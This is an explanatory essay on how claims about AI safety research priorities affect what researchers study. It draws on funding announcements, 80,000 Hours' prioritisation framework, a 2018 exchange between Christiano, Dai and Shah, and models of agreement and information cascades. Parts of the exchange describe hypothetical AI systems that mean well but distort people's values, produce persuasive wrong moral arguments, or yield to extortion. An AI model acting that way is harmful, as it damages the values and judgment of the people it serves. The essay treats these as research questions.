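# How claims about the most urgent problem in AI safety affect what researchers study

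## What a claim about research priorities says, and how it can reach a researcher

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some look for ways to train an AI to do what people intend, which is roughly what the field means by alignment. Others try to work out what happens inside a trained model, or design ways to catch a model that misbehaves, and a smaller number ask who will hold power once very capable systems exist. People and money are limited, so members of the field argue about which problem should come first. A prioritisation claim is a public statement that one research problem is more important or more urgent than others. Critics worry that such claims discourage work on the other problems.

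On 30 July 2025 the British government announced a fund for alignment research. Its press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, quotes the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". This is a mild prioritisation claim, since "one of" leaves room for other problems, and Irving doesn't say what should get less attention. But he has standing in the field, and the claim came with over £15 million in funding, with grants of up to £1 million for a project and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

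### Who does the research

The number of people who could act on such a claim depends on how broadly the field is defined. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, puts the number working to reduce risks from AI at under 10,000 worldwide. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its 2026 career guide, puts the number working on alignment and control alone at about 1,000 (control means getting safe work out of an AI that may not be aligned). For many other risks from AI, the number is in the tens.

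Some of these people work in safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, where they are a small part of the workforce. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, lists five large AI companies. Safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each company and less than 1 per cent at the lowest. Governments also employ researchers. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, according to *The Alignment Project*, its web page for the fund that Irving was announcing. Other researchers are academics, who need grants and publishable papers, or work at small nonprofits.

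Newcomers often enter the field through training programmes such as MATS, where a fellow spends some months on a project under an established researcher. Independent researchers work outside any university, company or institute, usually on grants or savings. They are hard to count because they don't appear on any staff list.

### Three things "most urgent" can mean

Someone who says "X is the most urgent problem" may mean any of the following.

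- *The share claim:* X deserves the largest share of the field's people and money.
- *The next-person claim:* the next researcher who is free to choose should go to X.
- *The personal claim:* you in particular should work on X.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Take a small town with twelve doctors and one plumber. Everyone agrees that medicine matters more than plumbing, and twelve to one may be about the right ratio. But the doctors have free appointments this afternoon, while the plumber has a two-month waiting list, so a thirteenth doctor would add very little and a second plumber would add a lot. The share claim is therefore true of medicine, but the next-person claim is false. Now suppose you are about to move to the town, and you are a trained teacher who faints at the sight of blood. The personal claim is also false of medicine, and would stay false even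 if two doctors retired and the town needed another. Real labor markets can resemble this example. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, rich countries already have plenty of doctors, which makes it hard for one more to contribute much.

Conversely, a problem may deserve only a small share of the field's effort and still be the best one for the next researcher to work on, if nobody is working on it yet.

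In a young field, the biggest problem may also be the one with the fewest researchers. In that case, the share claim and the next-person claim are both true, and the personal claim is true of many people. Treating the three claims as one does no harm then, but it starts to do harm as the field grows.

80,000 Hours is unusually clear that it is making a next-person claim. It ranks problems by where "an additional person" can do the most, given the effort that society already puts in. It suggests imagining a "world portfolio", the ideal spread of resources over all problems, and asking which problems are furthest below their ideal share. It also explicitly rejects the personal claim, saying that not everyone in its audience should work on its top problems, because an opportunity that fits a person better may let them do 100 times as much good. Yet the heading over the list is "the most pressing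 world problems", and a reader who stops there could take away any of the three claims. Irving's sentence is clearer than most. "Urgent" alone would be ambiguous, but "under-resourced" means that the problem has less than it should, which suggests a next-person claim.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual test for a next-person claim has three parts. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits it to Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, and sets it out in a form that one can calculate with. Importance (or scale) is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability (or solvability) is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort they now put in. Neglectedness is how little effort currently goes into it, in people or in money. The parts fit together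 like this:

> good done per extra person = (good done per fraction of the problem solved) × (fraction solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

The units in the middle cancel, so the product is the good done per extra person, which is the marginal value of a researcher on the problem. The last factor accounts for neglectedness. One new colleague is a 10 per cent increase for a group of ten and a 0.1 per cent increase for a group of a thousand. People do the easiest work first, so if nothing else changes, doubling the number of people on a problem halves the marginal value of the next one.

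80,000 Hours regards diminishing returns as the normal case, but says that returns may rise with each additional person when fewer than about a hundred people work on a problem. This could happen in research because someone working alone on a question has no colleagues to check the work and perhaps no reviewer who understands it, so a second and third person would make the first more useful.

One way to misuse the test is to treat neglect alone as a reason to work on a problem. Neglect is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons, and 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a case where the reason may be good. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health and very few institutes study its causes, but many scientists think it is extremely hard to do anything about.

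The other misuse, which is tempting when arguing for a favourite part of the field, is to combine the importance of AI risk as a whole with the headcount of that part alone. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale. A problem with 10,000 full-time staff gets 4, and each tenfold drop in staff adds two points. On the headcounts given earlier, "risks from AI" scores about 4 and "alignment and control" about 6, while a single risk with ten people working on it scores 10. Each of these groups falls partly within the one before it. A smaller problem should also get a lower score for importance, and 80,000 Hours warns that both scores must be for the same problem.

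Of the three factors, neglectedness is the one that a prioritisation claim can itself change within a few years. If people believe the claim and act on it, the problem becomes less neglected and the next-person claim becomes less true. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, estimated that around 300 people were working on it directly. The recent figure for alignment and control is 1,000. The two figures don't cover quite the same group, but if they did, and if importance and tractability had not changed, the next person would now do about 30 per cent as much good as a newcomer did then.

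That fall is only about one point on the logarithmic scale, and 80,000 Hours calls any difference of three points or fewer a close call. Growth of this size could therefore easily reverse the order of two similar problems within AI safety, but it would hardly affect a comparison between AI safety and a problem a thousand times more crowded. Importance has surely changed too, given how fast AI has advanced. The share claim may still be true. 80,000 Hours accepts the logic for its own list, which it says would need to be "totally different" if everyone followed its advice.

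Making a next-person claim in public is also difficult because hundreds of people hear it in the same month, and each can take themselves to be the next researcher. *Altruistic coordination* describes the resulting mistake with a term from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. He calls it "single-player thinking", which means choosing as if other people were not responding to what one does. According to 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, reasoning about one's own impact in isolation worked well enough when the community was small, but starts to fail once it has thousands of members who adjust to one another. For a group that large, 80,000 Hours recommends thinking about the whole portfolio: what the ideal spread of people would be, which way the present spread should move, and who is comparatively best suited to what.

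### How a claim could change what someone studies

Whether or not a claim is true in any of these senses, it matters for this report only if it changes which problem a researcher chooses to study. It could do so in several ways.

The most obvious way a claim about priorities can affect a researcher is by changing what she believes. She hears that X is the most urgent problem and comes to agree, either because she has gone through the argument or because she defers to someone she respects. If enough people defer one after another, the result can be an information cascade, in which later researchers copy earlier ones and ignore what they know themselves.

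A claim that a problem is urgent can affect what researchers study through status, even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Once well-regarded people call problem X urgent, a project on X impresses colleagues, while a project on another problem needs an explanation. 80,000 Hours expects a similar effect among people who want to do good more generally. Because they like to look good in front of their peers, they lean towards causes that are already popular and away from those that seem controversial or weird.

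A claim can influence researchers who never heard it, through their supervisors. A student or fellow usually picks a topic that the supervisor can and will supervise, so one mentor who changes her mind may redirect half a dozen projects. Funders sometimes provide supervision too. The UK AI Security Institute offers its grant holders an expert from its own alignment team, who helps shape the project and stays available afterwards.

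Claims about urgency can also reach researchers through hiring and grants. The fund that Irving announced grew quickly. By February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it held £27 million and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round due to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has a board of outside experts to guide the fund's research focus, so a handful of people's views about what is urgent can affect what dozens of teams do. By August 2026 the institute had closed applications and thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. On the same page, it still described the fund's subject as one of AI's most urgent problems. Researchers who had come to alignment out of conviction would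 presumably look for other support and carry on, but those who had come for the grant might not.

Finally, a claim about priorities can reach researchers through vocabulary. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the British change as part of a turn in policy, so the new name is at least partly a result of changed priorities. It may also affect what researchers study. Somebody who studies how AI could slowly distort people's values can easily call that safety research, but would have more trouble calling it security research. A broad name can also hide a narrow focus. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) acknowledges that "risks from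 artificial intelligence" had topped the list since 2016, while the profile behind it dealt mainly with AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. 80,000 Hours did not broaden the list to cover more of the other AI problems until June 2025.

The routes by which a claim can influence a researcher probably differ by job. An employee has a manager, and a fellow has a mentor. An independent researcher has neither, but a claim can still influence her through her own beliefs, the esteem of people she mostly meets online, and whoever reads her next grant application.

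### The rival hypothesis

Claims about research priorities may have almost no effect on what researchers study. Jobs, mentors and ease of publication may decide most choices of problem, and people may only use the claims afterwards to justify what the field was going to do anyway.

What researchers study seems to depend partly on what companies need and what can be published, not only on claims about urgency. The biggest group in Arb Research's survey works on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through repeated rounds of training. Arb estimates that this group has more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense", most of them in company teams, compared with 10 to 50 for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Companies need models that follow instructions in order to sell them, so they would pay for iterative alignment whatever anyone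 had said about urgency. Publication seems to have a similar influence. Arb concedes that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about, because two hours' reading per entry can find only so much. But Arb also offers the review to new researchers as a guide to their options, so they will see the same selection.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours thinks that most people never compare problems and end up with "whichever issue grabs their attention first". This is evidence against the idea that researchers weigh a claim and update their beliefs, but a loud claim could still influence them by grabbing their attention. Arb also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If so, neither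 public claims nor managers steer them much. But Altman was talking about people who already worked at OpenAI, and the choice of whom to hire could also have affected what was studied there.

The rival hypothesis and the one it opposes can also both be right, at different steps. Suppose a funder hears that X is urgent, believes it, and pays for twenty fellowships on X. Twenty students apply because the fellowships come with a salary and a mentor. They could truthfully say they study X for those reasons, but the fellowships would not exist without the claim. The British fund can't be used to separate the two explanations, because the claim and the £15 million came on the same day. Better evidence would be a claim that brought no money, money that came without a claim, or people starting to move into an area before it had any jobs.

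## The 2018 exchange over calling alignment the urgent problem

In 2018 three researchers argued at length, in public, about a prioritisation claim that was half a sentence long and not tied to any grant or job. Its author was mainly trying to explain what he meant by "alignment", and he mentioned in passing that some of the problems he was leaving out were less urgent. Another researcher worried that remarks like this could discourage people from doing work that he considered crucial, and the author partly agreed.

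The claim appears in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, published the post on his blog on 7 April and reposted it for alignment researchers in November. Most of the argument took place in the comments, where his main critic was Wei Dai, an independent researcher known outside the field for an early design for digital money.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

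Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, calling an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as she can to help. She is still aligned if she misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, the AI has made a mistake but its motives are fine. Teaching it more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

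Other people used "alignment" in a much broader sense. An article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contributed, defined it as the whole topic of how to develop advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes.

The two senses of "alignment" differ on cases where an AI means well but does something terrible. Christiano listed several such cases in another discussion after he wrote the post. In one, somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world unless the AI hands over resources, and the AI gives in, although its operator would on reflection call that a mistake. In another, an AI under competitive pressure runs simulations without knowing whether the simulated beings can suffer, and it turns out that they can. Christiano didn't count any of these as alignment problems, though the broad definition includes them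 all. He thought people would face them whether or not anyone built an AI, and that the techniques for solving them would probably have little to do with the techniques for building an AI that won't kill everyone.

Christiano grants in the post that a broader definition would be defensible, but he likes it less because it would include many subproblems that he thinks are "much less urgent" and that would probably need "totally different techniques". The difference in techniques is a good reason for having two words. People who train neural networks and people who study moral philosophy have different skills, and it helps to be able to say which of them one is looking for. Urgency is a matter of prioritisation, and it is an odd thing to put in a definition because anybody who adopts the word may also adopt the ranking. Christiano doesn't list the less urgent subproblems in the post or explain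 why they are less urgent, and one commenter asked him to do both.

Dai also had a more practical worry, that fewer people would look into the moral and philosophical questions if speakers and listeners defined alignment differently. When someone calls AI alignment the most urgent problem and means the narrow problem, a listener who has the broad one in mind may conclude that the field is already busy with those questions, since everyone in it says they work on alignment. If the speaker means the broad problem and the listener hears the narrow one, the listener may conclude that the moral and philosophical questions can wait.

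Christiano did not always use "AI alignment" in the narrow sense of trying to do what an operator wants. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for research proposals, he uses it more broadly to mean building systems that "robustly advance human interests". He adds that there will naturally be a bias towards topics he considers important. Because he was awarding the funding, applicants had good reason to find out which topics those were.

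Both men thought they were following established usage. Christiano had first used the term "control problem", which he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised the terminology in an email thread with about a dozen people. Christiano pointed out that practically all of MIRI's research fitted his narrow definition. Dai relied on what people at MIRI had published, which he thought had introduced the word to more readers than Christiano's writing had.

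### Motivation, competence and Dai's objection

Rohin Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley in the summer of 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment” on the Alignment Forum* (2019). He liked the definition because it suggested a way to divide up the work. The usual way was to define the behaviour one wants from an AI and then build something that optimises for it. Shah thought this was fragile, because a powerful optimiser can turn a small mistake in defining that behaviour into a disaster. He read Christiano as proposing instead that researchers first work out how to build an AI that is trying to help (the motivation problem), and then how to make it good enough at helping (the competence problem).

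The first advantage Shah listed was that this "isolates the major, urgent difficulty in a single subproblem", namely motivation. An incompetent AI that means well will make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. He also noted that humans seem able to solve the motivation problem. He could easily imagine a person honestly trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals.

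Dai agreed with most of this, but he objected that the split moved some problems he considered crucial and urgent out of alignment and into competence, which implied that they mattered less. His two examples were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. An AI could sincerely want to do both and still be bad at both. He thought the distinction between motivation and competence was useful, but that it did not match the distinction between urgent and non-urgent problems. He added that using "alignment" in the narrow sense felt like agreeing to Christiano's priorities, even when the context made that meaning clear.

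This seems right to me as a description of how categories work, and it doesn't require bad intent, which Dai never alleged. Shah later explained that he "wasn't even thinking about" problems like Dai's when he wrote the comment, because he considered them strategy problems and was talking about technical work. So he had ranked motivation above the rest of the technical problem, but Dai took the comment literally, as ranking it above everything else.

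### Value corruption

Dai was then drafting a post on what he called value corruption, in which AI meant to help people unintentionally damages or distorts their values. He argued from a known weakness of machine learning. A system that works well on familiar inputs may fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and people can construct inputs, called adversarial examples, that make it fail. Dai saw no reason to think human values were less prone to these failures.

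He described several ways in which a helpful AI could cause the damage. It could give people so much power, so fast, that their moral development could not keep up. It could offer them things that part of their mind cannot resist, as in a stronger form of social media addiction. While looking for ways to improve the world for us, it could in effect search for the options that our values misjudge most badly. When asked for help with a moral question, it could sincerely produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

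Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, but thought it was even further from alignment than other safety problems and should have its own name. He disliked "corruption" because listeners tend to think the speaker wants values never to change. He preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that we have preferences about how. Dai replied that this wording took a side in moral philosophy. Most mathematicians, he argued, want their beliefs about mathematics to be true, and would not say that they merely have preferences about how those beliefs evolve. If there are moral truths, he added, an AI that lets people drift away from them does something worse than go against their preferences, and Christiano's seemingly neutral phrasing made that failure sound milder. Christiano doubted that the difference mattered much for building an AI.

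### Christiano's estimate and Dai's

When asked why alignment was more urgent, Christiano said his reasons were entirely quantitative and that he knew of no simple argument. He put the chance that AI would be "solidly superhuman" within 20 subjective years at more than a third. (Subjective years roughly measure time by how much thinking and change happens, so they could pass faster than calendar years.) In those cases he expected misalignment to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. A third of 20 per cent is a little under 7 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent for each of the 20 years. He also thought the problem looked reasonably tractable, while influencing how society's values change seemed "maybe 10x less cost-effective".

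Dai thought the two risks were about equally large, each above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within that time. But he wasn't sure how to argue this with Christiano. They had discussed it before without getting close to agreement.

Christiano replied that somebody who thinks a risk is very large should presumably have a positive argument for it, and tried to supply one. Human values might depend heavily on people's surroundings. If so, the changes of a single generation might destroy half of the value of the future. There might be an even chance that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up our understanding of how to prevent them. In that case it would matter a lot how much people already understood when advanced AI arrived. He doubted this argument partly because it needs every step to hold, and partly because, if alignment were solved, careful people could let someone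 reflect in isolation, at their own pace, and take charge of their resources only afterwards. He also suspected that the real obstacle was most people's indifference to how their values change, rather than ignorance.

He also said he would be happy to fund work on the problem, and he called it a leading contender for what he would work on himself if alignment came to seem unappealing. A student who had read only the phrase "much less urgent" would not have guessed this.

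### Where the next researcher should go

Dai said that one more researcher might do more good working on value corruption than on alignment, even if the total risk from value corruption were ten times smaller. By his count, about 20 people worked full time mainly on AI motivation, and he knew of nobody working full time on value corruption. He did not know how to calculate the comparative benefit even roughly, but he suggested as a rule of thumb that a risk X times bigger should have X times as many people working on it. With 20 people on alignment, that rule would put at least two on value corruption, even on Christiano's view of the risks.

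A crude calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that the value produced by n people working on a problem is

> value = w × ln(1 + n)

where w is the importance of the problem and ln is the natural logarithm. An additional researcher then adds value at a rate of w / (1 + n). Give alignment a weight of 10 and 20 researchers, and value corruption a weight of 1 and no researchers:

> alignment: 10 / (1 + 20) = 10/21, or about 0.48
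>
> value corruption: 1 / (1 + 0) = 1

So the next researcher does about twice as much good on value corruption, the neglected problem, although alignment is ten times as important. After one person joins, the rate for value corruption falls to 1/2, still just above alignment's 0.48. After two join, it falls to 1/3. By these rates, the first two newcomers should work on value corruption and the third on alignment.

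The case for the second newcomer working on value corruption is weak, though, because the rate slightly overstates what a whole person adds. Computed exactly, the second newcomer adds 0.41 on value corruption and would add 0.47 on alignment. The first newcomer adds 0.69 on value corruption and would add 0.47 on alignment, so the advantage of value corruption is clear for the first newcomer by either method.

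The size of the field also matters. With the same weights, the first nine researchers should all work on alignment, and value corruption only becomes competitive for the tenth. A founder who tells a field of five that everyone should work on alignment may therefore be right, but the same advice may be wrong once the field has 20 people, even if the importance of the problems hasn't changed.

If Dai was right that the two risks are about equal, the weights are equal too, and the next 20 newcomers should all work on value corruption. The two men thus disagreed widely about the share claim, but if both accepted this model, they could have agreed to recommend value corruption to the next newcomer without settling how large the risk was.

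Christiano's factor of ten was an estimate of cost-effectiveness. Dai at first took it to mean that only 2 per cent of the future's value was at stake, and Christiano corrected him. If Christiano meant that the next person would do ten times as much good on alignment given the existing headcounts, his estimate already allows for crowding. The formula gives that result only if alignment has a weight of 210, which would imply an ideal ratio of roughly 210 to 1 in a large field. But Christiano told Dai he would be happy to recommend about ten people on motivation for each one on value drift, which fits a weight of 10 much better.

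Using a logarithm assumes that each doubling of the workforce (strictly, of n + 1) adds the same value, so the first person to arrive is the most productive. This is plausible if the first person can pick the easiest questions, but wrong if a new area has high fixed costs. Suppose four people's work must go into finding a method and a shared vocabulary before a fifth can produce anything. Five newcomers would then add a total of 0.69 if they all worked on value corruption and 2.14 if they all worked on alignment, so none of them should choose value corruption unless many others will too.

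The result also fails if value corruption is much harder to make progress on than the factor of ten already accounts for. If the same effort achieves less than about half as much, even the first newcomer should choose alignment. Christiano thought the returns to research were lower because most people don't care how their values change. Dai drew the opposite conclusion. If users care only a little about protecting their values, making protection easy becomes more important, and a small number of AI designers should be easier to persuade than all of their users.

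The formula doesn't account for the fact that nobody knows how hard a problem is until somebody has tried to solve it, which is a reason to study problems that nobody is working on. Dai argued that people should work on such problems now, if only to produce persuasive evidence of their difficulty if they turn out to be very hard. That evidence would be a reason to slow or stop the development of advanced AI, so it would be valuable even if the researchers solved nothing.

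### What Dai asked for and what Christiano conceded

Dai hoped Christiano would not discourage others from working on value corruption "so strongly that they don't even consider looking into that ...", because then they would never get as far as "forming their own conclusions". He said he saw no reason to convince Christiano himself, since their intuitions about the two risks were so different and the field still needed people working on motivation on either view.

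Christiano's answers came in several comments and don't point entirely the same way.

He conceded that it is bad "to use a definitional move to try to implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research", and that he should not have written the sentence about less urgent subproblems. He still wanted a separate word for the narrow problem, so that people could compare it with the others. He also said he didn't think it was obvious that alignment was a higher priority than the problems Dai had in mind.

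He was firmer about his remark on urgency. He agreed that he should be more careful, but he thought that motivation contains the most urgent part, felt comfortable saying so, and would keep saying it, perhaps with more hedging. He also argued that someone could say "X is more urgent than Y" while wanting ten people on X for each person on Y and believing that an extra person would currently do more good on Y. His claim was about how to divide researchers overall, and he allowed that the next researcher might do more good on the less urgent problem.

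He then promised to soften the post, but changed his mind in an addition to the same comment, where he said the wording basically reflected what he meant. He thought the broad definition was worse because it mixed important problems with a lot of less important ones. The narrow definition picked out one high-priority problem, though it did not cover them all. He said he would probably write a post or two about value drift and other important problems at some point. In September 2026, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* still contained the sentence he had said he shouldn't have written, and his concession appeared only in the comments.

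I think Christiano was right that a share claim and a next-person claim can differ, but this doesn't fully answer Dai. Dai was worried about people who were choosing what to work on next, and they would likely take the word "urgent" as advice.

Nobody in the discussion named a researcher who had avoided value corruption because of something Christiano or Shah had written. Dai's headcount was a guess, and he put a question mark after the 20. Value corruption may also have had no full-time researchers because it was hard to explain, offered no jobs, or had no agreed method. The exchange documents a worry and a concession by the person whose wording caused it, but it does not measure any effect on what people chose to study.

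### Reasons that came after the intuition

Shah had given Dai two reasons for thinking that motivation was the urgent part. He thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help us understand our values, and that it should avoid drastic, irreversible actions until then. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation, but this seemed to him a "further-away problem" and so less urgent.

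Dai asked why the problem was further away. Shah reread his sentence and withdrew it, explaining that he'd had an intuition that the problem wasn't urgent and had wanted to write something to that effect. He offered other considerations, such as the hope that aligned AIs would defend us against unaligned ones, then said he was really just confused about the topic and would need to think more.

Later in the discussion he described starting from an intuition and searching for the reasons behind it. He would not be surprised if half an hour of conversation showed the reasons to be wrong, but he would be a little surprised if it showed the intuition to be wrong. Many experts probably work like this, and an intuition can be well founded even when the person who has it can't explain it. But a reader who sees "further away and so less urgent" will take it for the result of an argument and may defer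 to it for that reason, even though it is an intuition she might not share.

Shah was weakly optimistic that humans would coordinate to deal with the problems Dai described, including metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. Dai also asked why the same optimism didn't make the problem of motivation less urgent, since humans could equally coordinate to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah answered that delaying AI meant interfering with something already under way, whereas there were no settled norms yet about how to use advanced AI, and that people find it easier to accept limits on their future selves than on their present ones. Dai replied that AI development had once not been under way either, and asked whether it would have been sensible then to leave alignment to coordination.

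Shah said that if he were much more pessimistic about coordination, he might not change his own work, because he was better at technical research, but he would change his advice to others. So an intuition he couldn't fully defend in a comment thread might still have mattered to people who came to him for advice. Dai expected the first people to work on these problems to be existing alignment researchers, who were also the people most likely to be reading the thread.

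### How to word a priority claim

Several norms for speakers come out of the exchange, and each of them costs something. A version of Christiano's claim that met all of Dai's requests might go like this:

> I think about ten people should work on getting AI to try to do what we want for every one who studies how AI could distort our values. The numbers now seem to be about twenty and none, so the next person might do more good on values. These are rough guesses, and I haven't compared either problem with governance.

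This is far more informative than "much less urgent". But it is three sentences long, in a post about something else, and most people who repeated it would probably keep only the first sentence. The numbers would also soon be out of date, and they look more precise than they are.

Dai pressed hardest for people to say which problems they had compared. Around the start of 2020, Shah titled an issue of his newsletter "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists". (Longtermists are people who give great weight to the distant future.) Dai suggested that Shah meant only some forms of AI risk, and asked him to say so. Shah replied that he was optimistic about all the proposed types of problem, including the philosophical ones, although he had recently become less hopeful about preventing a race between developers. Dai had misjudged the scope of the claim even after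 many exchanges with Shah, so an ordinary subscriber was unlikely to do better. When Dai asked for a full overview of his views on AI strategy, Shah said he didn't have time to write one. Requiring people to state the scope of their claims takes time from those who are asked for their opinions most often.

Keeping the ranking out of the definition is easier, but it doesn't settle which definition to use. In the same newsletter discussion, another participant defended a narrow meaning of "AI risk", arguing that a broad one would suggest to outsiders that all attempts to reduce the risk were equally worthwhile. Dai answered that the narrow category also contained problems of unequal worth. I think Dai had the better argument, but a broad word does make it harder to say that one part of a field matters more than another, which is sometimes true and useful to know. Changing terms also has drawbacks.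 Christiano had already changed the terms on his blog several times at other people's request, and he complained that each change made things more confusing.

Admitting that a ranking rests on intuition helps readers decide how much to defer to it. It also puts candid writers at a disadvantage. If Shah writes that he has a hunch and someone else writes with complete confidence, a newcomer who can't check either claim may follow the confident writer.

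Neither Dai nor Christiano wanted people to stop ranking problems in public, though that would be the simplest way to avoid discouraging anybody. Christiano had thought about alignment for years, and a student choosing a topic would lose the benefit of that thinking if he kept his opinion to himself. She would probably still hear his opinion secondhand, without the ten-to-one figure.

Christiano eventually adopted a separate term for the narrow sense of alignment. In December 2021 Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP (2021), asked him what alignment was. Christiano began with "alignment" and then corrected himself to "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do.

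## Should researchers act on their own priors? What the formal models show

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about what people owe each other when their intuitions differ. Christiano said that sharing "the reason for great concern" was a very basic norm of argument, while Dai thought it was "fine to disagree on these kinds of things" and wanted other researchers to go by their own priors. A prior is a person's degree of belief before some new evidence or argument, and people often can't fully explain where their priors come from.

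Suppose a student finds value corruption more worrying than well-known researchers do, and can't quite explain why. She could act on her own view or defer to theirs. Economists and philosophers have built simplified models of choices like hers. Some bear on whether she is likely to be right, and others on whether the field does better if people like her act on their own views.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

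Dai wrote that he tended to think "Aumann Agreement doesn't apply to humans". The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior for an event, and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. A posterior is a degree of belief after taking one's evidence into account. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

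Two hypothetical researchers, Anna and Ben, each start out giving a safety method a 50 per cent chance of working. Anna runs a test that is right two times in three, gets a positive result and moves to 67 per cent. Ben runs a separate test that is right four times in five, gets a negative result and moves to 20 per cent. They then tell each other only these two numbers. Because each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. Anna's evidence favours the method by 2 to 1 and Ben's counts against it by 4 to 1, which together give odds of 1 to 2 that the method works, so both end up at 33 per cent. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduced, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

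Now suppose Ben had started at 10 per cent. After they pool all their evidence, Anna is at 33 per cent and Ben is at about 5 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, and further discussion of the two tests won't make them agree. Dai probably had most reason to doubt the condition of shared priors, since he spoke of people reaching conclusions from their own "intuitions/priors". LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* lists a post on the theorem by Dai, who knew it well, and gives the further condition that both people are "genuine Bayesians", meaning that they revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Nobody quite does this, and no researcher could be certain that another does.

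Dai was right that the theorem doesn't oblige him and Christiano to agree, but that doesn't mean he could ignore Christiano's opinion. A different prior is a reason to move only part of the way towards the other person's conclusion. Ben, with his low prior and negative test, would estimate just under 3 per cent on his own, and hearing Anna's number should still roughly double that.

### How a field can copy its way into a mistake

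Other people's choices can reveal useful information, but they reveal less when those people were themselves following others. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General reputation slightly favours A, at 51 to 49. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. That choice cancels out the second person's own information, so she goes by reputation and also picks A. The third person learns nothing from the second, who would have picked A whatever she knew, so the third faces the same decision and picks A, as does everyone after.

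In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how often this sort of copying goes wrong. Applied to research, their model has people choose in turn between problem X and problem Y, which are equally likely at the start to be the better choice. Each researcher has a private hunch that is right, say, two times in three, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not their hunches.

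1. The first researcher follows her hunch.
2. The second infers the first one's hunch from her choice. If his own hunch agrees, he chooses the same problem. If it doesn't, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two chose the same problem, the third does best to copy them, whatever her own hunch. Her choice then tells the fourth nothing, so the fourth copies too, and so does everyone after that. This is an information cascade.
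4. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

The first two researchers both choose the better problem with probability 5/9, both choose the worse one with probability 2/9, and split with probability 2/9. After a split the process starts again, so the chance that the field settles on the worse problem is

> (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

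A thousand researchers choosing in this way do barely better than one working alone, who would be wrong 33 per cent of the time. If 15 researchers each followed their own hunch and then counted votes, the majority would be wrong only about 9 per cent of the time. Copying in a cascade is reasonable for each person because it improves her own chances a little, but it leaves those who come later worse off because they can no longer learn anything from her choice. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, and finds that a group may do better if some of its members have to rely on their own information alone.

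In this model, a respected researcher's public ranking is the first choice in the queue. Suppose she is right 70 per cent of the time, the other researchers' hunches are right 67 per cent of the time, and everybody knows this. Each of the others then does best to follow her even when their own hunch disagrees, so the field is wrong 30 per cent of the time, however many people join it. If she were right only 65 per cent of the time, the second researcher would trust his own hunch, and his choice would inform the third. The field would then end up wrong only about 24 per cent of the time, so it does better with the slightly worse leader. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that a field does better when its leader is slightly worse informed than her followers than when she is slightly better informed. People should follow a leader who is right 95 per cent of the time, though. To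 tell which kind of leader they have, researchers would need to know how accurate she is about priorities, but they mostly know how good her papers are.

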